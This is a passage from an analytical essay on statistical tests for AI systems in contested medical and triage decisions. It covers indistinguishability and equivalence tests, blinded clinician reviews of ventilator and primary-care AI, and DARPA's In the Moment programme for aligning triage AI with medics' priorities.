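½ (1 + ½ Σ |h(x) − a(x)|).

The term ½ Σ |h(x) − a(x)| is the total variation distance, or TV, between the two sources. It is 0 when both sources make each decision with the same frequency and 1 when they never make the same decision. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2. In the triage case, a system that always treats the thief first differs from the experts by 40 percentage points on each option, so TV is 0.4 and the best possible accuracy is 70%, as in the first table.

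TV is also the largest difference between how often experts and the AI make any kind of decision, including a fatal one. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a TV of 0.1. So even if a panel of perfect judges passed a system at the 55% limit, one in ten of its decisions could be something no expert would do.

Real panels are imperfect judges, so their accuracy can show that the sources differ but not that they are alike. If a panel reaches 70%, TV must be at least 0.4. If it reaches 50%, the sources may be alike, or the panel may not know what to look for. Researchers can also lower the best possible accuracy by hiding part of each decision, such as the rationale.

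### Rare errors

Suppose an AI decides exactly as experts do in 98% of cases. In the other 2% it does something any medic would recognise as a machine's mistake, such as ordering a tourniquet for a neck wound. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.02, and even a perfect judge who sees one decision at a time can identify the source only 51% of the time.

In the test with 857 judgements, the AI would make about 430 of the decisions, and about nine of those would be absurd. Even if the panel spotted all nine, the system would have a 73% chance of passing, compared with 80% for one that never made such mistakes, because the test averages the nine absurd decisions with hundreds of ordinary ones.

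However, a medic makes many decisions. Over 50 independent ones, the chance that the AI makes at least one absurd mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A judge who saw all 50 together could look for an absurd decision and name the source correctly up to 82% of the time, compared with 51% for a judge who saw only one decision. A claim of indistinguishability therefore means little unless it states how many decisions each evaluator saw at once.

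A better way to look for rare errors is to count the decisions that evaluators think no competent colleague would make, or that would have seriously harmed the patient. If they find none in 300 cases, the true rate could still be above zero. When each case has probability p of such a decision, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The general version is called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n cases without one.

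Three hundred clean cases therefore cannot rule out a system that would harm 100 of the next 10,000 casualties. Ruling out a harm rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases, which must resemble those in the field. Evaluators must also be able to recognise the harm. If they share their colleagues' mistaken trust in blood pressure, as in the earlier example of fit young casualties, they would mark none of the resulting errors.

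### Comparing a system with the experts' own disagreement

Other tests compare the system's decisions directly with the reference distribution, without a judge who guesses the source. Radiologists needed such a test because they often want to replace one kind of scan with another when nobody can check the true diagnosis. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) explains the method, called interchangeability, which is also the basis of the earlier comparison of organ outlines. Researchers measure how often two readers agree when both use the current method, and how often they agree when one uses the new method instead. If switching lowers agreement by less than a limit fixed in advance, the two methods are considered interchangeable.

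Evaluators have to compare the AI's decisions with the experts' patient by patient. Omoumi and Obuchowski criticise a study of spinal scans that compared the total number of abnormalities found with each method, because pooled results can hide differences in individual patients. In triage, an AI and a group of medics might each send forty of a hundred casualties to surgery, but not the same forty.

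Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, show why raw agreement can also mislead. They compared semi-automated software with an expert's manual measurements for choosing the size of a replacement heart valve. The software and the expert agreed 87.6% of the time, but when the expert measured the same 109 patients twice by hand, the two results agreed for 103 patients (94.5%). Switching to the software would therefore add about 7 percentage points of disagreement, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 12.2.

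For numerical measurements, Obuchowski and colleagues use an index that adds the squared difference between the two methods' averages to the variance of the new method, then subtracts the variance of the old one. A less variable method can therefore have some bias and still pass. Suppose medics score a casualty's urgency out of 100, and their scores for the same casualty have a standard deviation of 10. A system with a standard deviation of 6 could score every casualty 8 points too low and get an index of 64 + 36 − 100 = 0. That might be acceptable for a measuring instrument, but in triage a consistent bias could put the same kind of patient too far back in the queue every time.

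Gräfe, Beeskow and colleagues (2023), in *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort*, applied the index to AI software that estimates children's skeletal age from hand X-rays. They compared it with three expert readers on 243 children within the software's intended age range. The index was −14.3 (confidence interval −27.6 to −1.1), so the software differed from the readers less than the readers differed from one another.

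For boys alone, the interval ran from −26.0 to 12.7. Gräfe and colleagues still called the software interchangeable for both sexes because the estimate itself was below zero. But the boys' result is inconclusive, since the interval extends above the researchers' own limit of zero. At least one author is affiliated with the software's maker. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compares two X-ray views of children's hips, is stricter. Its researchers chose a limit of 3 degrees beforehand and required the upper confidence bound to fall below it.

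### The alternative annotator test

Research on language models has its own version of this comparison. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask when a model may replace human annotators, the people who label data for researchers. Their test needs at least three annotators and works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, score that person and the model by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label.
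2. Count how often the model scores at least as well as the person, and how often the person scores at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. The model beats that person if its proportion is significantly higher than the person's proportion minus an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

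Calderon and colleagues tested models from 2024 on images of skin lesions. The models could replace annotators on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so passing on one question about an image did not show that a model would pass on another.

Passing the alternative annotator test does not show that a model is indistinguishable from the annotators. The test is one-sided, so a model can pass by being closer to the annotators' shared view than they are themselves. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, the ideal model always gives the majority answer. In the triage case, that model treats the thief first every time, and a perfect judge can identify it 70% of the time.

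Users of the test sometimes overlook how much disagreement a pass on a small sample still allows. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts, calls its model "statistically indistinguishable" from three human annotators after it passed on what appear to be 29 items. The model and the annotators agreed on every item, but by the rule of three, that result still allows a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

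He, Leng and colleagues (2025) test for equivalence in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, using what they call a "Statistical Turing Test". They replace one annotator at a time with a language model and use two one-sided tests to check whether the group's level of agreement stays the same within a margin. Their model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact's fact-checking data (p = 0.155). A failed equivalence test may only mean that the sample was too small, so the PolitiFact result doesn't show that anyone could pick out the model.

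Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, object that an equivalence test rejects a model that increases agreement, even if it captures the annotators' shared view more reliably than a typical person does. Their own test again checks only whether the model reduces agreement. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, which passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best instructions for each. Their test is better than an equivalence test for labelling data, where researchers want one good label per item. For contested decisions, more agreement may simply mean that the system always takes the majority's side.

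### How wide disagreement lowers the bar

All these comparisons become easier to pass as the experts disagree more. The next table shows this for choices between two options, using the agreement version of Obuchowski's test. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen expert agrees with another expert, with a fair coin, and with a system that always picks the less popular option.

| How the experts split | Agrees with another expert | Agrees with a coin | Agrees with "always the minority option" |
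|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 50% | 10% |
| 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the test allows a system's rate of agreement with experts to fall five percentage points below the experts' rate of agreement with each other. A system that decides by coin flip clearly fails when the experts split 75 to 25, but passes when they split 60 to 40, given enough cases. At 50 to 50, every system passes, including one that always sends help to the person on the left.

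The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. On many cases like the thief's, with a large panel, a fair coin scores at least as well as the excluded expert 70% of the time, and the expert scores at least as well as the coin 80% of the time. The test allows a gap of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, and the gap here is only 0.1, so the coin would be expected to pass with several hundred such cases. Calderon and colleagues warn that although low agreement usually makes the test harder to pass, because the results are noisy, weak annotators can allow a model to pass. When agreement is low, they advise using more items and an allowance below 0.1, which would make the coin fail.

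Omar and colleagues instead let the margin grow with the annotators' disagreement, which a model may by default increase by up to a tenth. If agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the model may lower it by up to 0.01; if agreement is 0.3, by up to 0.07. A wider margin is reasonable for subjective labels, where agreement fluctuates more, but it gives a system the most freedom when experts provide little guidance.

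For that reason, Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where corrected agreement is at least 0.2. With two equally common options, experts who split about 72 to 28 on every case would reach that threshold. A set of only cases like the thief's would score close to zero, because two experts would agree 52% of the time, barely more than chance would predict. The recommendation therefore excludes the contested decisions that the criterion of indistinguishability is meant for.

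A wide spread among experts can also hide a different pattern of mistakes. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) treated three language models as additional annotators of moral values in tweets, news and forum posts. Because the annotators disagreed widely, Skorski and Landowska estimated the correct labels statistically from everyone's answers. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding moral content and to correctly reporting its absence. The models missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for people, but raised false alarms in 16.1% of the remaining texts, compared with 10.1% for people. A triage system with the same pattern of errors would overlook fewer internal bleeds than the medics but send more healthy people to surgery, and its rank among them would not show this.

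Researchers can recover some of the lost strictness by dividing up the experts. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group of annotators, because a model can pass overall while failing to represent a minority. In the triage case, a system that always treats the thief first would agree with all sixty experts who go by urgency and none of the forty who go by conduct. The separate results would show which side the system had taken, but not which side it ought to take. Researchers can easily overlook that second question. When experts still disagree after a larger group has considered an item, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, settle the disagreement by majority vote and calibrate their AI judge to the result.

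### Many decisions from one decision-maker

The weighted die from the first table passes every test of single verdicts in the triage case, but no expert in the example decides as it does. Sixty of the experts always go by urgency and forty always go by conduct, so each follows a consistent policy. A system that decided by rolling the die could treat the thief first in the morning and the bystander first in the afternoon, and it would have no reason to give either casualty for the difference.

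A judge cannot detect this from single verdicts, because one verdict from each of a hundred consistent experts looks the same as a hundred rolls of the die. The judge can detect it from several verdicts by the same decision-maker on similar cases, because a consistent expert gives the same answer every time, whereas the die soon gives a mixture. The judge's best possible accuracy rises from 50% with one verdict to 74% with two, 96% with five and 99.7% with ten. Real experts waver, so the actual figures would be lower, but the judge could still identify the die from a long enough series.

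By contrast, the system that always treats the thief first is no easier to identify from ten verdicts than from one. A judge can identify it 70% of the time in either case, because sixty of the hundred experts would have given the same ten answers. A test with single verdicts therefore favours the die over the consistent system, while a test with a series of ten strongly favours the consistent system. Evaluators deciding whom to trust with a year of casualties need the series. It should include near-identical cases, much as researchers check a model's consistency by rewording a case.

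A machine can pass a test on a series of decisions and still differ from the profession, whose members follow different rules. To match the experts over a series of any length, an army would have to give 60% of its machines a fixed rule of urgency and the other 40% a fixed rule of conduct. The bystander's chances would then depend on which machine arrived, as they already depend on which human medic arrives. An army that buys a single system will more likely apply one rule everywhere, and the forty experts' view will then disappear from practice without anyone having decided that it was wrong.

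## Blinded experiments in which clinicians review AI decisions

The University of Pennsylvania's Clinician Turing Test applies these statistics to ventilator settings recommended by an AI ventilator assistant, or AVA. PAIR Center (2025), the university research group that developed AVA, reports training it at seven health systems to recommend twelve interrelated settings at once. The patients in the test have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which the lungs fill with fluid. Too much air with each breath can injure these patients' lungs, and too little lets carbon dioxide build up.

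### The ventilator test

The protocol *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a planned experiment with 350 critical-care clinicians, including physicians and advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners, from six American hospitals. Each clinician reads nine vignettes, short case descriptions drawn from real patients, each with a treatment plan. The plan is either AVA's or the treatment the patient actually received, chosen at random with even odds for each clinician and vignette.

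The clinicians say whether they think each plan came from an AI or a human and how confident they are. They also judge whether the plan is safe and appropriate. The primary endpoint is how accurately they identify the source, which the researchers will analyse with an equivalence test that accounts for differences between clinicians and between cases. The safety and appropriateness ratings are secondary endpoints. They provide evidence on equal trust, but the study's main result concerns only indistinguishability.

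With 350 clinicians, the study would produce 3,150 judgements, enough for a fairly strict test. If answers from the same clinician had a correlation of 0.05, these would be equivalent to about 2,250 independent judgements, which would allow a margin of about three percentage points either side of 50%.

The number of patients may be a tighter limit. If all 350 clinicians see the same nine patients, the study will examine only nine of AVA's plans, each rated by about 175 clinicians. Even if all nine were safe, the true rate of dangerous plans could be as high as 28%. With the same number of reviews, the study could examine 315 plans if ten clinicians saw each patient, five of them with AVA's plan. If none of those plans were dangerous, the upper limit would fall to about 1%.

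Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a start date of 5 December 2025 and a planned completion date of 1 May 2026. The registration describes eight vignettes per clinician, four from each source, but the protocol has nine. The trial was still enrolling in February 2026, and the team does not appear to have published results by early December. PAIR Center (2026), a list of the group's talks at the American Thoracic Society's conference in May, includes no talks on the test.

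### Whether a pass would signal safety

Gazola and colleagues argue that a pass would be "a strong preclinical signal of safety and appropriateness". Their reasoning is that qualified clinicians gave the comparison treatments to real patients, so plans that look the same to other clinicians should be about as safe. Even if that is right, a pass would show only that AVA is as safe as current practice, which has known faults.

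PAIR Center's *Improving Sepsis Care with AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* notes that ventilator care still varies between clinicians and between hospitals, despite evidence-based guidelines. The center's *Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation* (2026) describes a trial in 12 intensive-care units that used prompts in the electronic record to encourage clinicians to give smaller breaths, which the evidence supports.

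Schmid and colleagues, from the same group, measured how closely an AI system can follow such practice. Their 2026 conference abstract compares clinicians with an existing, unnamed AI system for ventilator settings in 11,228 patients. The guideline they used recommends 6 millilitres of air per breath for each kilogram of predicted body weight. The clinicians' median was 6.9 and the AI system's was 6.8, with almost the same spread. Clinicians may have good reasons to exceed 6 in a particular patient, but to the extent that they were wrong to do so, the AI system was wrong too, and a blinded panel would have little chance of telling the two apart.

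Schmid and colleagues then asked two language models to adjust the AI system's recommendations to follow the guideline. One of them, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, chose a volume of 6.0 or less for at least three-quarters of the patients, whereas at least three-quarters of the clinicians' own settings were 6.1 or more. A judge who assumed that every volume up to 6.0 came from the AI and every larger one from a clinician would be right about 75% of the time or more. The adjusted system would therefore fail a test of indistinguishability that the original system, which departed from the guideline as the clinicians did, could pass.

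Llama 4's good overall median also hid a serious problem. For patients with acidic blood (a pH of 7.2), the model recommended raising the volume by a median of 5.3 millilitres per kilogram, compared with 0.15 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding 5.3 to the usual 6.8 would give about twice the volume in the guideline. An intensive-care clinician would probably object to such a plan, so a blinded review could catch the error if the vignettes included patients with acidic blood.

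The safety ratings would be better evidence of such errors than guesses about the source. A clinician who expects an AI to follow guidelines precisely and people to be careless would attribute a careless plan from AVA to a human. That wrong guess would make AVA seem harder to distinguish from human clinicians, but the same clinician might still rate the plan unsafe. If the aim is to learn whether AVA is safe enough for a trial with patients, the safety ratings should count at least as much as the guesses.

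### Two tests of clinical writing

Until AVA's results appear, completed tests of clinical writing give some idea of how to interpret a score near chance. In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, published in 2023, a University of Florida model called GatorTronGPT wrote 30 passages in the style of clinical notes. The researchers mixed these with 30 written by physicians. An endocrinologist and a cardiologist, who both co-authored the paper, labelled each passage as human or AI. One was right 43% of the time and the other 55%, averaging 49.2%.

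This average is better evidence than the researchers' 30% pass mark, but it comes from only 120 answers. Even if the answers were independent, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 57%, so the model would fail an equivalence test with limits of 45% and 55%.

The two physicians also rated the passages from 1 to 9. The model's notes scored 7.00 for clinical relevance and consistency, compared with 6.97 for the human notes. But the model's notes didn't describe real patients, so the physicians could judge only whether a note was plausible. Both physicians took one passage for human work even though it reports that a single examination found both a small hiatal hernia and a moderate-sized one, which would leave a treating clinician unsure of the hernia's size.

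In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract clinical details from human-written reports, then had Microsoft's Phi-4 write new reports from those details. Four physicians and five medical trainees each read 100 reports in English and French and judged whether a human or AI had written each one. They were right 60% of the time, which was significantly better than chance, but the paper still concludes that the AI's reports were indistinguishable from human ones. An automatic classifier was right 98% of the time.

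By the earlier formula for the best possible judge, an accuracy of 98% means that the total variation distance between the two sources is at least 0.96. The human panel's 60% would have established only that it was at least 0.2. Experts can therefore do little better than chance even when the two sources are very different. The result does not show that the reports were bad, because the classifier relied on patterns of wording, which might not matter to a patient's care.

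Rouhizadeh and colleagues consider it dangerous that doctors have trouble recognising AI reports, because invented details could then spread unchecked. Gazola and colleagues would treat the same difficulty as a sign of safety. The two views are compatible if the danger depends on the quality of the content. Looking like a colleague's plans does no harm when an AI's plans are sound, but it removes one reason for a reviewer to look more closely at any that are unsound.

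### A completed test in primary care

The Pennsylvania group has completed a blinded review of a different system, which suggests diagnoses and orders for older patients. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) used records of 707,598 visits by people aged 65 or over. They had no ground truth for so many visits, so they used imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce what people did. Their neural network predicted which of 669 diagnoses and 1,000 orders, such as blood tests, scans and referrals, the clinician would record at each visit.

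They also made a second version of the model. They asked clinicians to name colleagues who were especially good at diagnosis, identified 25 clinicians from the answers, and trained the model further on their visits.

Ten primary-care clinicians then reviewed 799 later visits that the researchers had kept out of training. For each visit, the reviewer saw one list of diagnoses and orders, chosen at random from those of the general model, the version with extra training, and the clinician who had seen the patient. Reviewers did not know the source of the list. They marked each item they disagreed with and added any they thought was missing, and each mark or addition counted as one disagreement. Streiffer and colleagues considered two sources equivalent if their average numbers of disagreements per visit differed by less than one.

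| | General model | Model with extra training on 25 clinicians | Clinicians' own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses listed per visit (median) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Disagreements about diagnoses (median) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra disagreements about diagnoses, on average (90% interval) | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) | – |
| Orders listed per visit (median) | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Disagreements about orders (median) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
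| Extra disagreements about orders, on average (90% interval) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) | – |

The models' diagnoses were equivalent to the clinicians' by the study's definition, but the models' orders were not. The extra training made no significant difference.

Streiffer and colleagues report these differences as negative numbers, such as −0.31 for the general model's diagnoses. They must have subtracted the model's count from the clinicians' count, because the differences for orders are also negative and the medians show that reviewers disagreed more with the models' orders than with the clinicians'. The table reverses the signs so that a positive number means more disagreement with the model.

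Reviewers disagreed more often with the models' diagnoses, with about 31 more disagreements per hundred visits for the general model. This difference falls within the margin but is statistically significant, because the interval excludes zero.

That margin was generous. The median visit produced one disagreement about diagnoses whichever source the reviewer saw, so a margin of one would let a model double the typical number. With a margin of half a disagreement, both models would have failed, since both intervals extend to 0.53. Streiffer and colleagues say they fixed the margin in advance, but they did not register or publish a protocol beforehand that would have let others confirm this.

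The comparison with real clinicians was still valuable because it showed that reviewers found as much to dispute in a typical list from a clinician who had met the patient as in one from the model. Without it, a disagreement at a typical visit might have made the model seem poor. Every reviewer saw all three sources, so a strict reviewer raised the count for each of them. With only ten reviewers, though, another panel might have produced a different result.

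Streiffer and colleagues were inspired by Turing, but they didn't ask reviewers to guess the source. Like the MYCIN study, theirs measured acceptance, so its equivalence result is evidence that reviewers trusted the models' and clinicians' lists equally rather than that they couldn't tell them apart. Reviewers might well have recognised some of the models' lists, which typically contained six or eight orders, compared with four in the clinicians' lists.

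### Why diagnoses passed and orders failed

Much of the models' success with diagnoses came from earlier diagnoses in the patient's record. Streiffer and colleagues measured performance with the c-statistic, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that always ranks a visit with a given diagnosis above a visit without it. The general model averaged 0.896 across all diagnoses, but 0.651 without the earlier diagnoses. Removing any other kind of information made only a modest difference.

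This is a sensible way to predict what a clinician will write down. A patient who had diabetes last year almost certainly has it now, and the model's c-statistic for common conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure was close to 1. But this approach makes equivalence on diagnoses weaker evidence that the model could recognise a new illness. Testing that would require reviewers to judge only the diagnoses that were new to each patient.

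Orders depend more on what the clinician decides that day. The general model's average c-statistic for orders was 0.786, but only 0.567 for one type of flu vaccine, barely better than guessing. The typical reviewer added no missing orders, so most disagreements were about orders the models had included. The models also failed the equivalence test when the researchers measured disagreements as a proportion, which accounts for reviewers having more to object to in longer lists.

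Some of those objections may have been minor. Streiffer and colleagues point out that clinicians often choose between equivalent laboratory tests, and a reviewer might reject one simply because they would have ordered another. The models also had less information than the clinicians they imitated. Those clinicians had talked to the patient, while the models received only the medical record and the symptoms extracted from the visit note.

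A count of disagreements treats minor and serious objections alike. Adding a missing diagnosis of heart failure counts as one disagreement, and so does adding acid reflux. In an analysis of five common conditions, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, heart failure was the only one for which reviewers had significantly fewer disagreements with the clinicians' diagnoses than with the general model's. The difference was not significant when measured as a proportion. The result is tentative, but it is a reason to have reviewers rate how much harm each error could cause.

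### When reviewers share the habits being imitated

A model that imitates clinicians will also imitate their omissions. In the primary-care study, the typical reviewer removed no diagnoses from a list but added one, whether a model or a clinician wrote it. The models may have missed the same diagnoses that clinicians tend to miss, although the published medians do not show whether they did.

Streiffer and colleagues warn about this themselves. They consider imitation reasonable where practice reflects shared medical knowledge, but say that unequal care and failures to recognise disease should be "targets for correction". They say clinicians often overlook delirium, heart failure and depression in older adults. As an example, they cite a widely used algorithm that learned from patients' past use of health care. It predicted well but systematically underestimated how much care Black patients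 needed.

Blinded review gives only partial protection here. A reviewer with more time than the original clinician may notice an omission caused by haste. But a reviewer trained in the same way may miss an omission that the whole profession makes, as in the earlier example of medics who trust blood pressure too much. Streiffer and colleagues found no marked differences in disagreement by age, sex, race or insurance, but they caution against taking this as evidence that the underlying care was fair. If clinicians, the model and the reviewers all overlook depression in one group of patients, disagreement for that group stays low.

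The results for the version with extra training show that choosing better experts to imitate is not a simple remedy. Its c-statistic, averaged over all diagnoses, was lower than the general model's 0.823, and reviewers did not prefer it. Streiffer and colleagues suggest that the 25 admired clinicians may have seen more complex patients or documented visits differently. Their peers may also have admired them for reasons that had little to do with diagnostic skill.

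### A test in which nobody guesses

In the emergency-ranking study mentioned earlier, by Logan Ellis and colleagues, 32 hospital clinicians assess 20 patients from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. Each clinician scores ten patients for severity and ranks them by severity and by urgency, then does the same for the other ten with help from one of two tools. The first tool calculates the share of a patient's routine laboratory results that fall outside the normal range. The second is an AI model called ETHOS-ARES, which learned from hospital records to simulate how a patient's condition might develop.

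To test indistinguishability, the researchers measure how far each clinician's and each tool's assessments are from the clinicians' consensus. They then fit a statistical classifier to separate each tool from the clinicians, and repeat this with each clinician in the tool's place. They will call a tool distinguishable only if it is easier to separate than over 90% of the clinicians.

With 32 clinicians, a tool could be easier to tell apart from the rest than 28 of them and still count as indistinguishable. The rule therefore has the same weakness as an ordinary significance test. The rule also tests for outliers, so a tool that matched the consensus on all 20 patients would probably pass, even though no single clinician is likely to match it that often.

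The study's main analysis, which measures correlation with the clinicians' consensus, is even easier to satisfy. With 20 cases, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6. Suppose a tool ranks 19 patients in the consensus order but puts the sickest patient last instead of first. Its correlation with the consensus would still be 0.71. One advantage of also having clinicians review the decisions is that they would see this problem immediately.

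In the second half of the study, Logan Ellis and colleagues will check whether clinicians' rankings move towards the tool's after they see its output. In practice, clinicians would know that the score came from a tool and might be influenced by it, which source blinding leaves out. If the rankings do move, later agreement between clinicians and the tool would be weaker evidence that the tool is right, because its output would have partly caused the agreement. The study is likely to detect only large effects, of about two places in the ranking. The team finished collecting data in January 2026 and published the protocol in July, without results.

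### Single cases and continuing care

These studies are most useful for finding a system's faults before it reaches patients. Streiffer and colleagues needed ten reviewers' time to learn that their models' orders were not ready, and they put no patient at risk. A failure still needs interpretation, since a ventilator system that follows the guideline more closely than clinicians do could also fail the test. It helps if reviewers mark specific items, as they did in the primary-care study, because a guess about whether a decision came from a clinician or an AI doesn't give developers anything to investigate.

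A pass is harder to extend to real care because a vignette shows one moment in a case that other people have already organised. Logan Ellis and colleagues present their patients as slides, each opening with a short handover note, and acknowledge that this may not reproduce the time pressure of a night on call. Someone also chose what to include in that note, and a system that does well with a tidy summary may do worse when a laboratory result is missing or the recorded weight is wrong.

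Ventilator care also consists of many decisions, each of which affects the next. In a vignette about a real patient, clinicians have chosen all the earlier settings, but a system in charge of the ventilator would continue from settings it had chosen itself. Suppose it sets the volume of each breath 1% higher than a clinician would, given the current setting. No reviewer would notice this in a single vignette. If the system repeated the error every hour, the volume would be 27% higher after a day, rising from 6.8 millilitres per kilogram to about 8.6.

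As in the triage case, nobody can observe what would have happened under the option not taken, so even if a patient died on the clinicians' settings, that would not show that AVA's plan was better.

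## Experiments on willingness to delegate: DARPA's In the Moment programme

The clinicians in those reviews judged one plan or one list at a time. Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme show medics several triage decisions by the same decision-maker and ask whether they would delegate such decisions to that decision-maker. This is closer to the choice an army makes when it deploys a system.

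When a decision has no ground truth, an army cannot base its trust in an AI on accuracy scores. DARPA's call for research proposals, *In the Moment* (2022), suggests that the AI should instead share the priorities of people the army already trusts. It treats trust as willingness to delegate. This view draws on research on organisations that describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor them.

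DARPA also wanted an AI whose priorities users could reset, because a commander's priorities may change from one mission to the next. Engineers can build a fixed attitude to risk into a self-driving car, by contrast, because the rules of the road rarely change.

### From organ outlines to medics' priorities

DARPA borrowed its method from medical imaging, where researchers compare organ outlines drawn by software with those drawn by experts. In the Moment instead compares "decision-maker attributes", such as a medic's willingness to take risks. Researchers measure these attributes in trusted experts to obtain a reference distribution, then check where the AI falls relative to it.

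Comparing outlines tests the finished work, but an attribute only summarises how someone tends to choose. Two medics can have identical attitudes to risk while only one can recognise internal bleeding, so an AI that matches an expert's attributes may share the expert's priorities without the skill.

The reference distribution could also come from very few people. DARPA expected the evaluation team to supply perhaps three to five trusted decision-makers, and in the programme's first phase the AI had to match the largest cluster among them. If the army drew five experts at random from the hundred in the thief case, a majority of the five would favour the bystander about 32% of the time. The AI would then have to match the minority view of the profession. The second phase avoids this problem by matching the AI to one named person.

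### How an experiment runs

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists the programme's contractors. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure people's priorities, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the AI systems, and CACI International runs the evaluation. The call for proposals barred the evaluator from doing either of the other jobs, so no company could grade its own system.

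The experiments broadly follow these steps:

1. Participants answer triage questions that force a trade-off, such as whether to treat several moderately wounded people or one who is close to death.
2. Researchers turn the answers into a profile of the participant's priorities.
3. Developers set one AI system to a profile close to the participant's and another to a distant one. A baseline system receives no profile.
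4. Researchers calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely each system's decisions match the participant's priorities.
5. Participants read each system's decisions without learning whether a person or a machine made them.
6. Participants rate how much they trust each decision-maker and choose which one they would delegate to.

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe one way of calculating the score. They represent a person's priorities as a probability distribution, because a medic who usually tries to save the most lives may not do so every time. They then compare it with the AI's distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the divergence is

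½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose a medic picks the option that saves more lives in 80% of cases. An AI that always picks that option has a divergence from the medic of about 0.11, and one that picks it 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.28, so the first AI is better aligned with the medic.

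The main results concern four attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues' *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* defines them roughly as follows.

| Attribute | What a medic with a high score does |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Gives priority to patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
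| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when danger threatens |
| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

The choice between the thief and the bystander is a question of merit focus. A medic's concern for personal safety is harder to transfer to a machine. Copying that caution may protect the medic if the AI is advising one, but if the AI controls a robot, it would delay treatment to protect equipment.

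McVay and colleagues also put participants in a virtual-reality emergency where they could act more freely. Their written answers predicted the order in which they treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. The attributes therefore capture more than how people answer questionnaires, although treating virtual casualties is still different from treating real ones.

### Steering a language model towards a profile

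Developers first tried telling a language model what to value. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* supplied triage questions whose options are labelled high or low, mostly for one attribute at a time. *ALIGN* tested four models on these questions. Without steering, the models picked the option that fitted the target about 50% of the time, the same score they would get by giving the same answer whatever the target was. A written description of the target raised their average accuracy to between 66% and 75%.

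A later method, described in *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), separates judging the options from choosing one. Given five similar cases with their scores as a guide, the model scores every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, writing a short reason before each score. A formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile in straight-line distance.

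Suppose the thief belongs to the medic's own unit and the bystander does not. Commander A cares a great deal about merit (0.8) and little about affiliation (0.2), while Commander B cares little about merit (0.3) and a great deal about affiliation (0.8). With the invented scores below, the system would treat the bystander first for Commander A and the thief first for Commander B.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from Commander A | Distance from Commander B |
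|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Treat the bystander first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

The developers can inspect the scores, and the system can reuse them for a new commander without running the language model again. But the formula leaves out medical need unless someone includes it as an attribute. If the thief were bleeding to death and the bystander had a sprained wrist, the scores for merit and affiliation might stay the same, in which case the system would still treat the bystander first for Commander A. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a newer version that also predicts which attributes are relevant to a case, which could help if it learns to ignore merit when someone is dying.

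Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions and on ratings of chatbot replies, not on triage. With small models, it chose the option nearest the target 55% to 56% of the time, modestly better than chance. A larger model from 2024 reached 59% on the moral questions and 68% on the chatbot replies. These models are well behind current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurately developers could steer a system today.

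A more lasting finding may be that models have trouble matching some profiles. When Adams and colleagues described the target profile in words, the models struggled to match a profile with low scores on every moral value, because their training had taught them to prefer the opposite. Scoring the options first reduced this problem. An army that wanted an AI to match a particular medic would need to know whether the model was replacing that medic's priorities with its own.

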